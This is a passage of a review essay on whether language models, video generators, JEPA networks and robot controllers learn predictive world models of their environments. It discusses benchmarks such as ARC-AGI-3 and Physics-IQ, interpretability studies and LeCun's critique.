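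To discourage such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues also trained the network to predict its own later internal state, an approach they compare to LeCun's JEPA, which also predicts representations. On the shortest-path taxi data, the best version raised the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of routes that were valid with occasional detours from 69 to 73 per cent, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on random walks instead, with ordinary next-token prediction, had raised the compression score to 0.50. These results come from one dataset, but they give little support to the idea that the next-token objective was the main obstacle.

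### From small networks to frontier models

Next-token training can produce a coherent model, as it did in Othello-GPT, but the shortest-path taxi network shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee one. We can't infer from either result how often frontier models have coherent models. They learn from far more varied data, which should help if the random-walk result carries over to them. But they also learn about thousands of domains at once, and for many of these they see nothing comparable to Othello-GPT's 20 million complete game records, which all start from a known position.

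The few tests on general language models are too old or too small to settle the question. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave models, all now more than two years old, clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21. Larger models from the same family did better on some scores. Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters had a distinction recall of 0.57, compared with 0.23 for the version with 8 billion, but their compression scores were too close to tell apart.

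The 2025 study also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. For each system, the models received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not label the values as forces, so the models had to recognise what they were as well as calculate the missing ones. Such models can state Newton's law of gravitation when asked, so the result suggests that they failed to apply it.

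Agents can also check their surroundings, as Brooks wanted robots to do. The taxi network had to work out its location from its own list of turns, but an agent on a computer can list the files in a folder when its record of earlier commands is confusing. Checking the folder still doesn't show the agent what an untried command would do.

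## Can large language models predict what will happen in an environment?

Researchers have looked for foresight in large language models by examining the models' internal activity, asking them to predict how an environment will respond to an action, and putting them into games whose rules nobody has explained to them. These methods test different things, because a model can hold a fact internally without using it to predict anything, and a model that predicts well when asked may still act without predicting.

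### Inside the model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2 models. The probes could be used to estimate a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the activity its name produced, and roughly when a historical figure died from the activity that person's name produced. The evidence that the models use these coordinates is thin, because the work relied on probes apart from small experiments on single neurons. A map of cities also can't be used to predict what an action would change.

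Researchers at Anthropic gave stronger evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by editing a model's activity and observing how its answers changed. They built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features led to an answer, then altered those features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model was combining two facts, Dallas's state and that state's capital, and its answer depended on which state it had represented in the intermediate step.

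The same team gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and let it write a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". Inserting a new final word worked in about 70 per cent of cases in a sample of 25 poems. The model therefore planned how the line would end before writing it, although it produced one token at a time. But it was planning its own words, which it controls, and it may not control what happens in an environment. The tracing method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

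In July 2026, Gurnee and other colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads internal activity by its effect on what the model will say later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, set out the mathematics. Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the activity in layer ℓ at position *t* of the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) the activity in the last layer at the same or a later position. The lens is the average, over many positions and prompts, of

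∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

Each of these derivatives measures how much a tiny change in the model's activity at one point would alter its output at another. Multiplying the activity by the average of these derivatives gives a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say. The definition therefore includes the effect of a small intervention, whereas an ordinary probe measures only correlation. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the concepts they found this way support verbal reports, internal reasoning and use in new tasks.

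The lens provides only limited evidence of foresight. In tests on the model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the lens's error is largest in the early layers, and that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence. Many of these pairs concern the word the model is about to write, and others involve a few key positions that affect, or depend on, much of the text. The lens therefore mostly reveals short-range preparation and a few important concepts. Like the tracing work, it shows that models compute with internal representations, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what a command will do to a computer.

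### Asking a model what an action will do

Researchers can directly test LeCun's claim that agents cannot foresee the results of their actions by asking a model for a prediction and comparing it with what happens. Some early systems used such predictions to choose actions. In RAP (2023), one language model proposed moves and predicted the position after each, while a search procedure explored the possibilities. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this let a model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4 at a block-stacking puzzle when GPT-4 reasoned in writing without search. WebDreamer has a model predict the result of each candidate action on a web page, then takes the action with the best predicted result. It worked for one step, but got worse as it predicted further ahead.

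In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such predictions. They gave models the record of a real session in a text environment, ending with an action, and asked for the environment's next response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. They tested commercial models with no examples and with three, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions.

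| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |

In a fifth environment, which imitates the responses of software tools, no prompted model predicted any response exactly, while the trained model predicted 49 per cent of them exactly.

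Exact matching gives no credit to a response that has the right content in different words. GPT-5 scored 35 per cent in ALFWorld with no examples, below the weaker GPT-4o-mini's 45 per cent, but 67 per cent with three examples. Three examples can hardly have taught GPT-5 how cupboards and drawers work, so its first score was probably low because of its phrasing. The low figures in the table therefore understate how well the models can predict what will happen, by an unknown amount.

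A planner has to chain predictions, so errors compound. If errors are independent, a model with 77 per cent accuracy per step has about a 7 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right, while one with 99.9 per cent accuracy has about a 99 per cent chance. To test how much this matters in practice, Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks in an environment simulated by the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real one. They divided the replays' success rate by the success rate of agents that worked in the real environment from the start. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

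Even the WebShop figure is higher than you would expect from the simulator's accuracy per step. A purchase takes at least three steps (a search, a click on a product and a checkout), and a simulator that is right 79 per cent of the time would get all three right only 49 per cent of the time. Many of its mistakes evidently didn't affect whether the purchase succeeded. Much of the remaining shortfall came from search results, which the simulator had to invent. When the team started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for the agent GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

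The trained simulator had learned more than the layouts in its data. Agents succeeded about as often in it as in the real ALFWorld, even when the researchers rearranged rooms or added new types of room. Reliability fell when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. A SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o had a ratio of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which does things that GPT-4o seldom does. Training on 1,000 sessions from each of four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not among them. Because both training sets had 4,000 sessions, this comparison separates variety from quantity, which the taxi and Othello experiments could not fully do. Variety made the difference, at least for weaker agents. The average ratio hardly changed for the four agents that supplied the sessions.

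Those results concern models from 2025 and earlier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested newer ones on 2,170 moments from real agent runs in terminals, software projects, web pages, phone apps and other environments. Each model was given the history and the next action, and predicted how the environment would respond. A second language model compared the prediction with the real response and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Results that follow strictly from the action, such as the contents of a file, had to match exactly, but details that can't be predicted, such as process numbers, only had to be plausible.

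GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the general-purpose models, 58 out of 100. The top general-purpose score was 66 on software projects and 59 on terminals, but only 37 on web search, where even a perfect understanding of search engines would not reveal what is on the web today. These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and other judges gave higher scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The judges agreed that factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, which means the models predict the form of a response better than its content.

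Training a model to predict one kind of environment can improve its predictions in others. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict only terminal responses. Its score on terminal responses rose from 33 to 47, and its score on software projects rose from 52 to 63.5, although this training included no software projects. This counts against premise 4, which denies that additions like this training can close the gap. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning to put existing knowledge into a form that the judge rewards.

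A model can correctly predict how an environment will respond without tracking its state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file may produce no informative output. A model can correctly predict an empty line, fail to track the deletion, and make a wrong prediction only when someone lists the folder twenty commands later.

LeCun's charge is therefore too strong for software and text environments. Models can often predict the next response, though their accuracy varies widely between environments. But an agent that can make such a prediction may not make one before it acts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes three newer methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that use reinforcement learning to train an agent to predict the results of its actions as well as to succeed.

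### Games without instructions

A model that has read millions of terminal sessions may predict a terminal's response from memory. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to rule this out by using games the model has never seen. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told what the actions do, which object it controls or how to win, and has to find out by acting. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

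The score measures how economically a player learns. If a typical human who completes a level needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a ceiling of 115 per cent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A level that it doesn't complete earns nothing. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and only actions in the game count. This penalises trial and error heavily and rewards a player that can work out the result of a move without making it.

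*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent in March, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September using what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, a simple program that connects any model to the games on the same terms. The March results therefore did not prove that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar environment.

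On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same games, but with a different harness. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, uses features that OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is the fair figure to compare with Sol's.

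TNW is right about comparisons between models. But a harness that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't supply the rules of a game, so Astra must still have worked them out itself. The gap suggests that it did worse in the Standard harness largely because it lacked a reliable way to keep what it had learned. Extra reasoning did not make up for this, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Astra was shown the same games in both harnesses, so perception doesn't explain the gap either, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* holds that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on this benchmark.

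OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completes all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The earlier low scores were therefore partly due to poor record-keeping. This fits Byrnes's point about knowledge that never enters the weights, which is lost if the surrounding program discards the text. But agents with good records are the relevant case for an argument about danger, because companies already build them.

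Astra's play also gives some evidence about how it succeeded. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. An agent that simply tried things and reacted, as Brooks's robots did, would be unlikely to do that. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order.

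The most direct evidence comes from a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs that modelled the patrols and searched for a route, and another that compared its predictions with what it then observed. Astra thus built a world model, in the sense used in reinforcement learning, during the game. Because part of the model was in ordinary code, the result applies to Astra and the code together. It still contradicts the claim that such a system cannot form a predictive model of an environment it has never read about.

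The games are small, deterministic and closed, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Developers could also have trained their models on the public games, or imitations of them, in the months after the release. That training would teach a model how to explore such games, but not the rules of the semi-private ones.

### Where prediction still fails

Models have more trouble when they must infer the state of an environment. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting conditions. In TextWorld it did not, so it had to infer much of the state from the history. Accuracy was lowest in TextWorld among the four environments in the table, though differences in wording also lowered it. In a 2024 test on text games, models had particular difficulty with arithmetic and with changes that happen without an action by the player, such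 as a sink continuing to fill after someone turns on the tap.

Models also do poorly on everyday physical events. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites WorldPrediction, a 2025 test in which a model sees a situation before and after an action and must choose which of several actions came between. Even the strongest models scored far below humans. In ENACT, from 2026, frontier models had to follow the results of several actions in a physical setting and did little better than chance, while humans were highly accurate. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra. They also depend on understanding images, so a model could fail them because it misreads the scene or because it doesn't know what follows.

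Building structures is difficult for agents even in a game they can control by writing programs. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents based on frontier models in a shared online world where they had to find food, make tools, fight and build. An agent's earlier actions affected what it could do later. Most agents managed basic survival and crafting, but building was much harder. It required finding a valid site and assembling a shelter of up to 37 parts, from foundations to furniture. *ASIWorld* evaluated complete systems, and a shelter also requires materials and long preparation, so the failures cannot all be attributed to poor spatial prediction.

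An agent can have a low success rate even if it understands its environment well. Another 2026 test, Task2Quiz, scored agents on their tasks and then asked them questions about the environment they had worked in. As the tasks got harder, the agents' success rate fell sharply, but their answers stayed about as good. The survey concludes that an agent may complete tasks without understanding the world, but the results suggest at least as strongly that agents understand their surroundings and fail to use what they know.

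## Do video models learn physics?

Video directly shows the everyday physical events that language models handle poorly. If networks trained on video learn how objects behave, developers could attach such a network to a language model, which would weaken premise 4. If they learn shortcuts instead, training on video has the same problem as training on text.

### Two ways to learn from video

Most video generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to a clip and train a network to remove it, usually with a text description and the first frame as guides. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps, working on all the frames together. It has to generate every visible detail. Developers can add actions by training a network on recordings paired with control inputs, such as key presses, and having it produce each frame from the earlier frames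 and the latest action. Such a generator can show a planner the result of a particular move, which the footage generator in the four-room building could not.

In JEPA, LeCun's alternative to generators, an encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers *z*, called a representation. A predictor then estimates the next representation from the current one and, if the data include actions, from the action *a*:

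*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Training compares *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ with the representation of the actual next frame, so the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. It could also leave out everything, because giving all frames the same representation would make every prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and much of the work on JEPA is about preventing it.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained a predictor to estimate the representations of the hidden parts from the rest. To keep the encoder from producing the same representation for every input, they compared the predictor's estimates with the output of a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. This stage used no action data. They then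 froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with the robot's actions as an extra input.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, included actions from the start and used a simpler remedy for collapse. Their network learns by minimising

‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(*Z*).

The first term is the prediction error. The second measures how far the representations *Z* of many frames depart from a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets its weight. An encoder that gave every frame the same numbers would make the first term zero but the second large. LeCun co-authored both papers.

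### Copying the nearest example

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether a video generator can discover physical laws from video alone. They trained standard generators on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, in which simple shapes move according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. They could simulate as much training video as they wanted, so they also tested the effect of scale.

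Kang and colleagues found that video models generalised perfectly within the range of their training videos, and that results improved with scale when familiar elements appeared in new combinations. The models failed outside the training range, and the researchers concluded that scaling alone would not be enough. The models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. They gave most weight to colour in choosing that example, followed by size, velocity and shape. For example, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares would tend to continue a video of a blue ball as if the ball were a blue square, whereas a model that had learned Newton's laws would ignore the colour.

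The taxi networks trained on shortest paths failed in a similar way after detours. Training on pixels thus doesn't prevent a network from learning shortcuts. LeCun could accept this, because he expects pixel prediction to fail, but it counts against the claim that language models learn shortcuts because they are trained on text.

Commercial generators were trained on far more varied video than Kang and colleagues' networks. Many of their clips are too poor to measure, so it is hard to check whether these generators also copy the nearest example. *PhysWeep* (2026) describes attempts to get one public generator, LTX-Video, to show a pendulum swinging at various speeds. Only one of 130 clips passed the checks.

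Further training may extend what a generator can do. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes a generator trained by reinforcement learning to produce more physically realistic motion. The only pendulums in its training videos were simple ones, such as a clock's, but the paper reports that the behaviour carried over to new set-ups and that the generator also learned to produce several collisions among several objects. The evidence for both claims is a selection of sample videos, which is weaker than a score on a fixed set of tests.

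### Looking real and being right

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses real experiments instead of simulated ones. The researchers ran 66 experiments twice each, such as a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, and filmed them from three angles. A model receives the start of a video and a description, then generates the next five seconds. The models tested at the time, including Sora and Runway, showed very little physical understanding, and the most realistic-looking videos were not reliably the most accurate.

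In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that, of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring. The new score averages four comparisons between the generated video and the real one. Three measure how well the movement overlaps in location, in location and timing, and in location and amount. The fourth compares the pixels. Because two real takes of the same experiment also differ, each result is scored relative to the same comparison between the two real takes. If the real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.4, that part of the score is 0.4/0.8, or 50 out of 100.

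None of the six generators in the audit did well. Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo-1.5 at 33.4 and Wan 2.2 at 32.2. The ranking differed considerably from the one under the old rules, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, but in April 2026 it scored only 15.7 with the same descriptions and 26.5 with better ones. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop with further runs but do not explain it. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, and its physics can evidently get worse.

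Scores have since risen. By November 2026, the leaderboard included FLUX 3 with 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro with 50.0, according to *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026). Both reached 54.7 when each generated eight videos per scene and a selection procedure picked one. Such a benchmark can also underrate a model, because a video loses points if it shows a different but physically possible outcome.

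Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid that problem by measuring whether a video obeys a law, without comparing it to a recording. They choose relationships that hold at any scale. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v*, for example, reaches a height *H* = *v*²/4*g* and lands at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Dividing one by the other gives

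*H*/*R* = 1/4,

whatever the speed, the gravity or the size of the picture. Software tracks the ball and checks the ratio. Other tasks check that two pendulums of equal length swing in time although their weights differ, or that a rolling wheel turns as far as it travels.

The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 such tasks, and results varied widely between areas of physics. Coherence, meaning whether objects persist and move continuously, makes up 15 per cent of a video's score, and the measured physics makes up the other 85 per cent. A video that is too incoherent gets no credit for its physics. A perfectly coherent video that broke the law being tested could score only 15, so the best generator must have got much of the physics right. Gao and colleagues also found a gap between coherence and physical accuracy, which supports the original Physics-IQ finding with evidence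 from newer models.

The results in *Apple-π* (2026) are more worrying for planning. Video models did worse on cases that involved several laws in succession than on cases that involved only one. When several laws apply in succession, each event starts from the position and speed that the previous one produced. A planner that looks several actions ahead relies on this kind of chain. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

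### Reasoning and acting in generated video

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) made the stronger claim that Veo 3, a generator from Google DeepMind, could solve a broad range of visual problems zero-shot, meaning without training for the specific task. The researchers gave Veo an instruction and had it produce an eight-second video that carried out the task. They also argued that Veo 3 had improved on Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. But Veo includes a component that rewrites the instruction before the generator receives it, and the tests treated the two as a single system, so some of the reasoning may have happened in text.

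Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested the claim on Veo 3 with a standard set of problems. Its results were promising on short, local problems, such as keeping a scene spatially coherent, but worse on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own. Veo 3 dates from mid-2025, so these results don't show what later video generators can do.

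An agent can act inside Google DeepMind's Genie, unlike in a finished clip, because Genie generates a scene while a user moves through it. If the user turns around and then back, the same room should still be there, so the system has to preserve the state of places that are out of view. When Genie 3 launched in August 2025, the company said that its worlds stayed consistent for several minutes, according to BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds*. Google later told game developers that a scene lasts about a minute before it becomes chaotic, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*.

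Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, doubled that to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. That is long enough to rehearse picking up a cup, but not an hour's work in a kitchen. Google DeepMind also says that the model simulates collisions and airflow more accurately, but this is the developer's description, not a benchmark result. The company admits that objects can still drift, especially in long sessions or after many changes, according to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*. *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4*, on the technology site kv.by, adds that the model does not always get complex physical interactions right.

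### Surprise at impossible events

Since a JEPA produces no video, researchers need another way to find out what it has learned. Psychologists face the same problem with infants, who can't describe what they expect. In a violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show an infant a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure whether the infant looks longer at the impossible one.

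*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The network predicted the representations of the coming frames, and the researchers measured "surprise" as the distance between these predictions and the representations of the actual frames. The network passed if this distance was greater for the impossible video of a pair, which would happen half the time by chance. V-JEPA passed 98 per cent of the time on one set of videos, 66 per cent on another and 62 per cent on a third.

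The 98 per cent comes from IntPhys, which tests only a few properties, such as whether hidden objects continue to exist. Smaller versions of V-JEPA had uneven results across a wider range of properties. On the second set, they recognised whether an object had proper support 98 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for untrained networks. They did not do measurably better than untrained networks on collisions, on whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on whether objects keep their colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the networks received too few frames per second to follow such events.

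A network that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video scored barely above untrained networks. These scores support LeCun, a co-author, less strongly than they appear to, because the comparison has weaknesses. The language models had to say in words which video was impossible, whereas the researchers read V-JEPA's answer from its prediction error. One of the language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also several generations old. Garrido and colleagues write that the results do not mean that language models or pixel predictors cannot learn intuitive physics.

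These results do show that a network can acquire some physical expectations from ordinary video, without labels or built-in concepts of objects. Training on 128 hours of video, less than 1% of a child's 16,000 waking hours, was enough to score above chance. But V-JEPA's training included no pushes, and predicting where a ball will roll after a push is harder than noticing that it has vanished.

### Planning with a JEPA

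In V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues trained a video model to predict the effects of actions and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. They gave the robot a picture of the desired result, and a planner searched for actions that the model predicted would bring the scene's representation closer to the picture's. The arms could grasp objects they had not handled before and put them down elsewhere, although none of the training data came from those laboratories and the model had received no training on the task or reward for success.

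This is good evidence that passive video combined with a small amount of interaction can support planning. There was less than one hour of action data for every 16,000 hours of passive video. But picking up and placing an object are short tasks, and the planner was given intermediate goals as pictures, so it did not have to work out the stages itself.

LeWorldModel makes it easy to follow how such planning works. It starts with random sequences of actions *a*₁, …, *a*_H, and the predictor works out where each would lead. The planner scores a sequence by the distance between the predicted final representation and that of the goal,

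‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_goal‖²,

keeps the best sequences, generates similar ones and repeats the process. To limit compounding errors, the robot carries out only the first few actions before planning again.

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. In simulated tasks, it beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position but did slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm. It also did worse at the simplest task, navigating between two rooms, possibly because the second term of its training formula suits varied data better than simple data.

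Maes and colleagues repeated the surprise test in three of their environments. When an object jumped to a random place, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose clearly in all three. When an object changed colour, the rise was too small to be significant. They take this as a sign that the network is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But objects don't normally change colour by themselves either, and V-JEPA had also shown no measurable gain on colour changes. An abstract representation may leave out things that matter. When they turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into images, the overall scene was right, but the images partly lost details such as the angle of the robot's gripper, which can decide whether the robot grasps a cube or knocks it over.

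LeWorldModel also needs recordings that cover the environment well, and it can plan only over short periods. The language and video networks that failed outside their training range depended on coverage in a similar way. Nobody has run a test like Kang and colleagues' on JEPA at the same scale, so predicting representations could still lead to more general rules than predicting pixels does.

### Combining video models with language models

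The highest Physics-IQ Verified score that O'Mahony and colleagues report comes from combining two designs that LeCun rejects. In their system, K2V, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the first frame and the description, and predicts how the scene will develop over the next five seconds. It divides the events into stages and writes an instruction for each. An image editor follows each instruction to alter the previous picture, and the language model checks the result before accepting it and assigning it a time in the video. Wan 2.2, a diffusion model, then fills in only the motion between the pictures. K2V raised Wan 2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 without further training. A smaller version of Wan scored 50.0 with K2V, well above the larger version on its own.

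O'Mahony and colleagues conclude that language models already contain the physical reasoning that the generator lacks. The result suggests that Gemini can predict the outcome of many simple experiments, but Gemini learned from images as well as text, and the image editor also contributed. K2V also holds the picture still once the language model predicts that nothing more will happen. This prevents stray movements, which lower scores on this benchmark, so part of the gain may come from steadier video.

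They suggest that the combination works because writing out the stages one by one supplies steps that a diffusion model lacks. A diffusion model handles all the frames together, and according to a theoretical result they cite, it can't perform a chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers in its network, however many times it removes noise. Physical events form such chains, since a falling domino can hit the next one only after it has been hit itself. Step-by-step generation, which LeCun's formula treats as the source of failure, seems to help here.

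Google DeepMind also combines the two kinds of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash checks the frames that Genie 4 generates to see whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan. SMARTmania describes a demonstration in which the larger Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as captions, and the two models together simulated a humanoid robot playing draughts.

JEPA can be attached to a language model too. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to one, and the combined system achieved the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests. This makes premise 4 harder for LeCun to defend, because the better JEPA gets at predicting physical events, the easier it becomes for developers to give a language-model agent the ability he says it lacks. The agent could propose an action, have the JEPA predict the outcome and choose another if the predicted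 outcome is bad. In V-JEPA 2's experiments, robots already choose actions using predicted outcomes, for tasks that last seconds.

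## Does knowledge from text carry over to robot control?

V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms using predictions learned from video. Developers of general-purpose robots more often start with a language model that has also learned from images, and train it to produce movements. The results are a test of whether the model's words are grounded. If language models were in the position of Bender and Koller's octopus, knowing about coconuts wouldn't help them control a robot arm that had never handled one. If the knowledge does help, it must be connected to objects well enough to guide action. But these models have also seen pictures of coconuts, so a success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

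### From words to movements

Early systems kept language and movement apart. In SayCan (2022), a language model planned the steps, and separate estimates showed which of the robot's skills were feasible at that moment. PaLM-E (2023) fed images and sensor readings into the language model itself. RT-2 (2023) took a model pretrained on images and text and trained it on robot actions and web tasks together (He, Xie and colleagues, *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, 2026). Robot controllers built this way are called vision-language-action models. When RT-2's developers trained the same kind of network on robot data alone, it did far worse with unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

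Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the start-up Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters and works in a loop:

1. A language model with 4 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3, takes in up to four camera views, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the language model's internal activity. It starts from random noise and refines it in five steps into a sequence of 50 movements, which is one second of motion on most of the robots.
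3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the network plans the next sequence from new images.

Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

log π(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊H | *o*, *C*)

over many recordings, where the *a*'s are the recorded movements, *o* is what the robot has recently sensed and *C* is the prompt. This objective rewards matching the recorded movements and doesn't include predicting their results, so it produces what LeCun calls a reactive agent.

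π0.7 has a further component that does predict. An image generator draws what the cameras should see once the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door, is complete. The controller then finds movements that lead from the current view to that picture. The generator works in pixels, which LeCun advises against, and it predicts the result of a subtask, not of each movement.

### New homes and unusual instructions

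Physical Intelligence released its first general controller, π0, in October 2024, and π0.5 followed in April 2025. In its list of publications, the company says that π0.5 can clean a kitchen or bedroom it has never seen, but gives no success rate. In the newsletter *Startups to Join*, rayansmalik puts the success rate in unseen homes at about 80 per cent, although only 2.4 per cent of the training data came from mobile robots in homes. Something evidently carried over from the rest of the data, but these figures don't separate the contribution of text from that of other robots' recordings.

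Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, using sequences of three to six instructions. It did considerably better than π0.5 and π0.6. It was also better at following indirect requests, such as picking up an object you would use to eat soup, and the generated pictures improved this further. In another test, the researchers asked for rubbish to go into the tub and dishes into the bin, although the recordings always showed the reverse. π0.7 complied more often than its predecessors. The company ran all of these tests itself, and the models differ in more than one way.

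In the best-known example, the robot controller π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it through the steps in words. According to Live in the Future, the training data contained only two episodes with an air fryer. In one a robot pushed the appliance shut, and in the other a robot put a plastic bottle inside. The person supplied the plan, but the controller had to connect the words to an appliance that was rare in its training data.

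Good results in familiar scenes are weaker evidence, because a controller may not be using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) compared a controller trained with instructions to a copy trained on camera images alone. Over 24 simulated tasks, the first succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time and the second 44.6 per cent. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the image was usually enough to identify the task. *APT* (2026) reports that most vision-language-action models treat instructions as labels for tasks from their training, and that their success rates collapse with new objects, skills or combinations.

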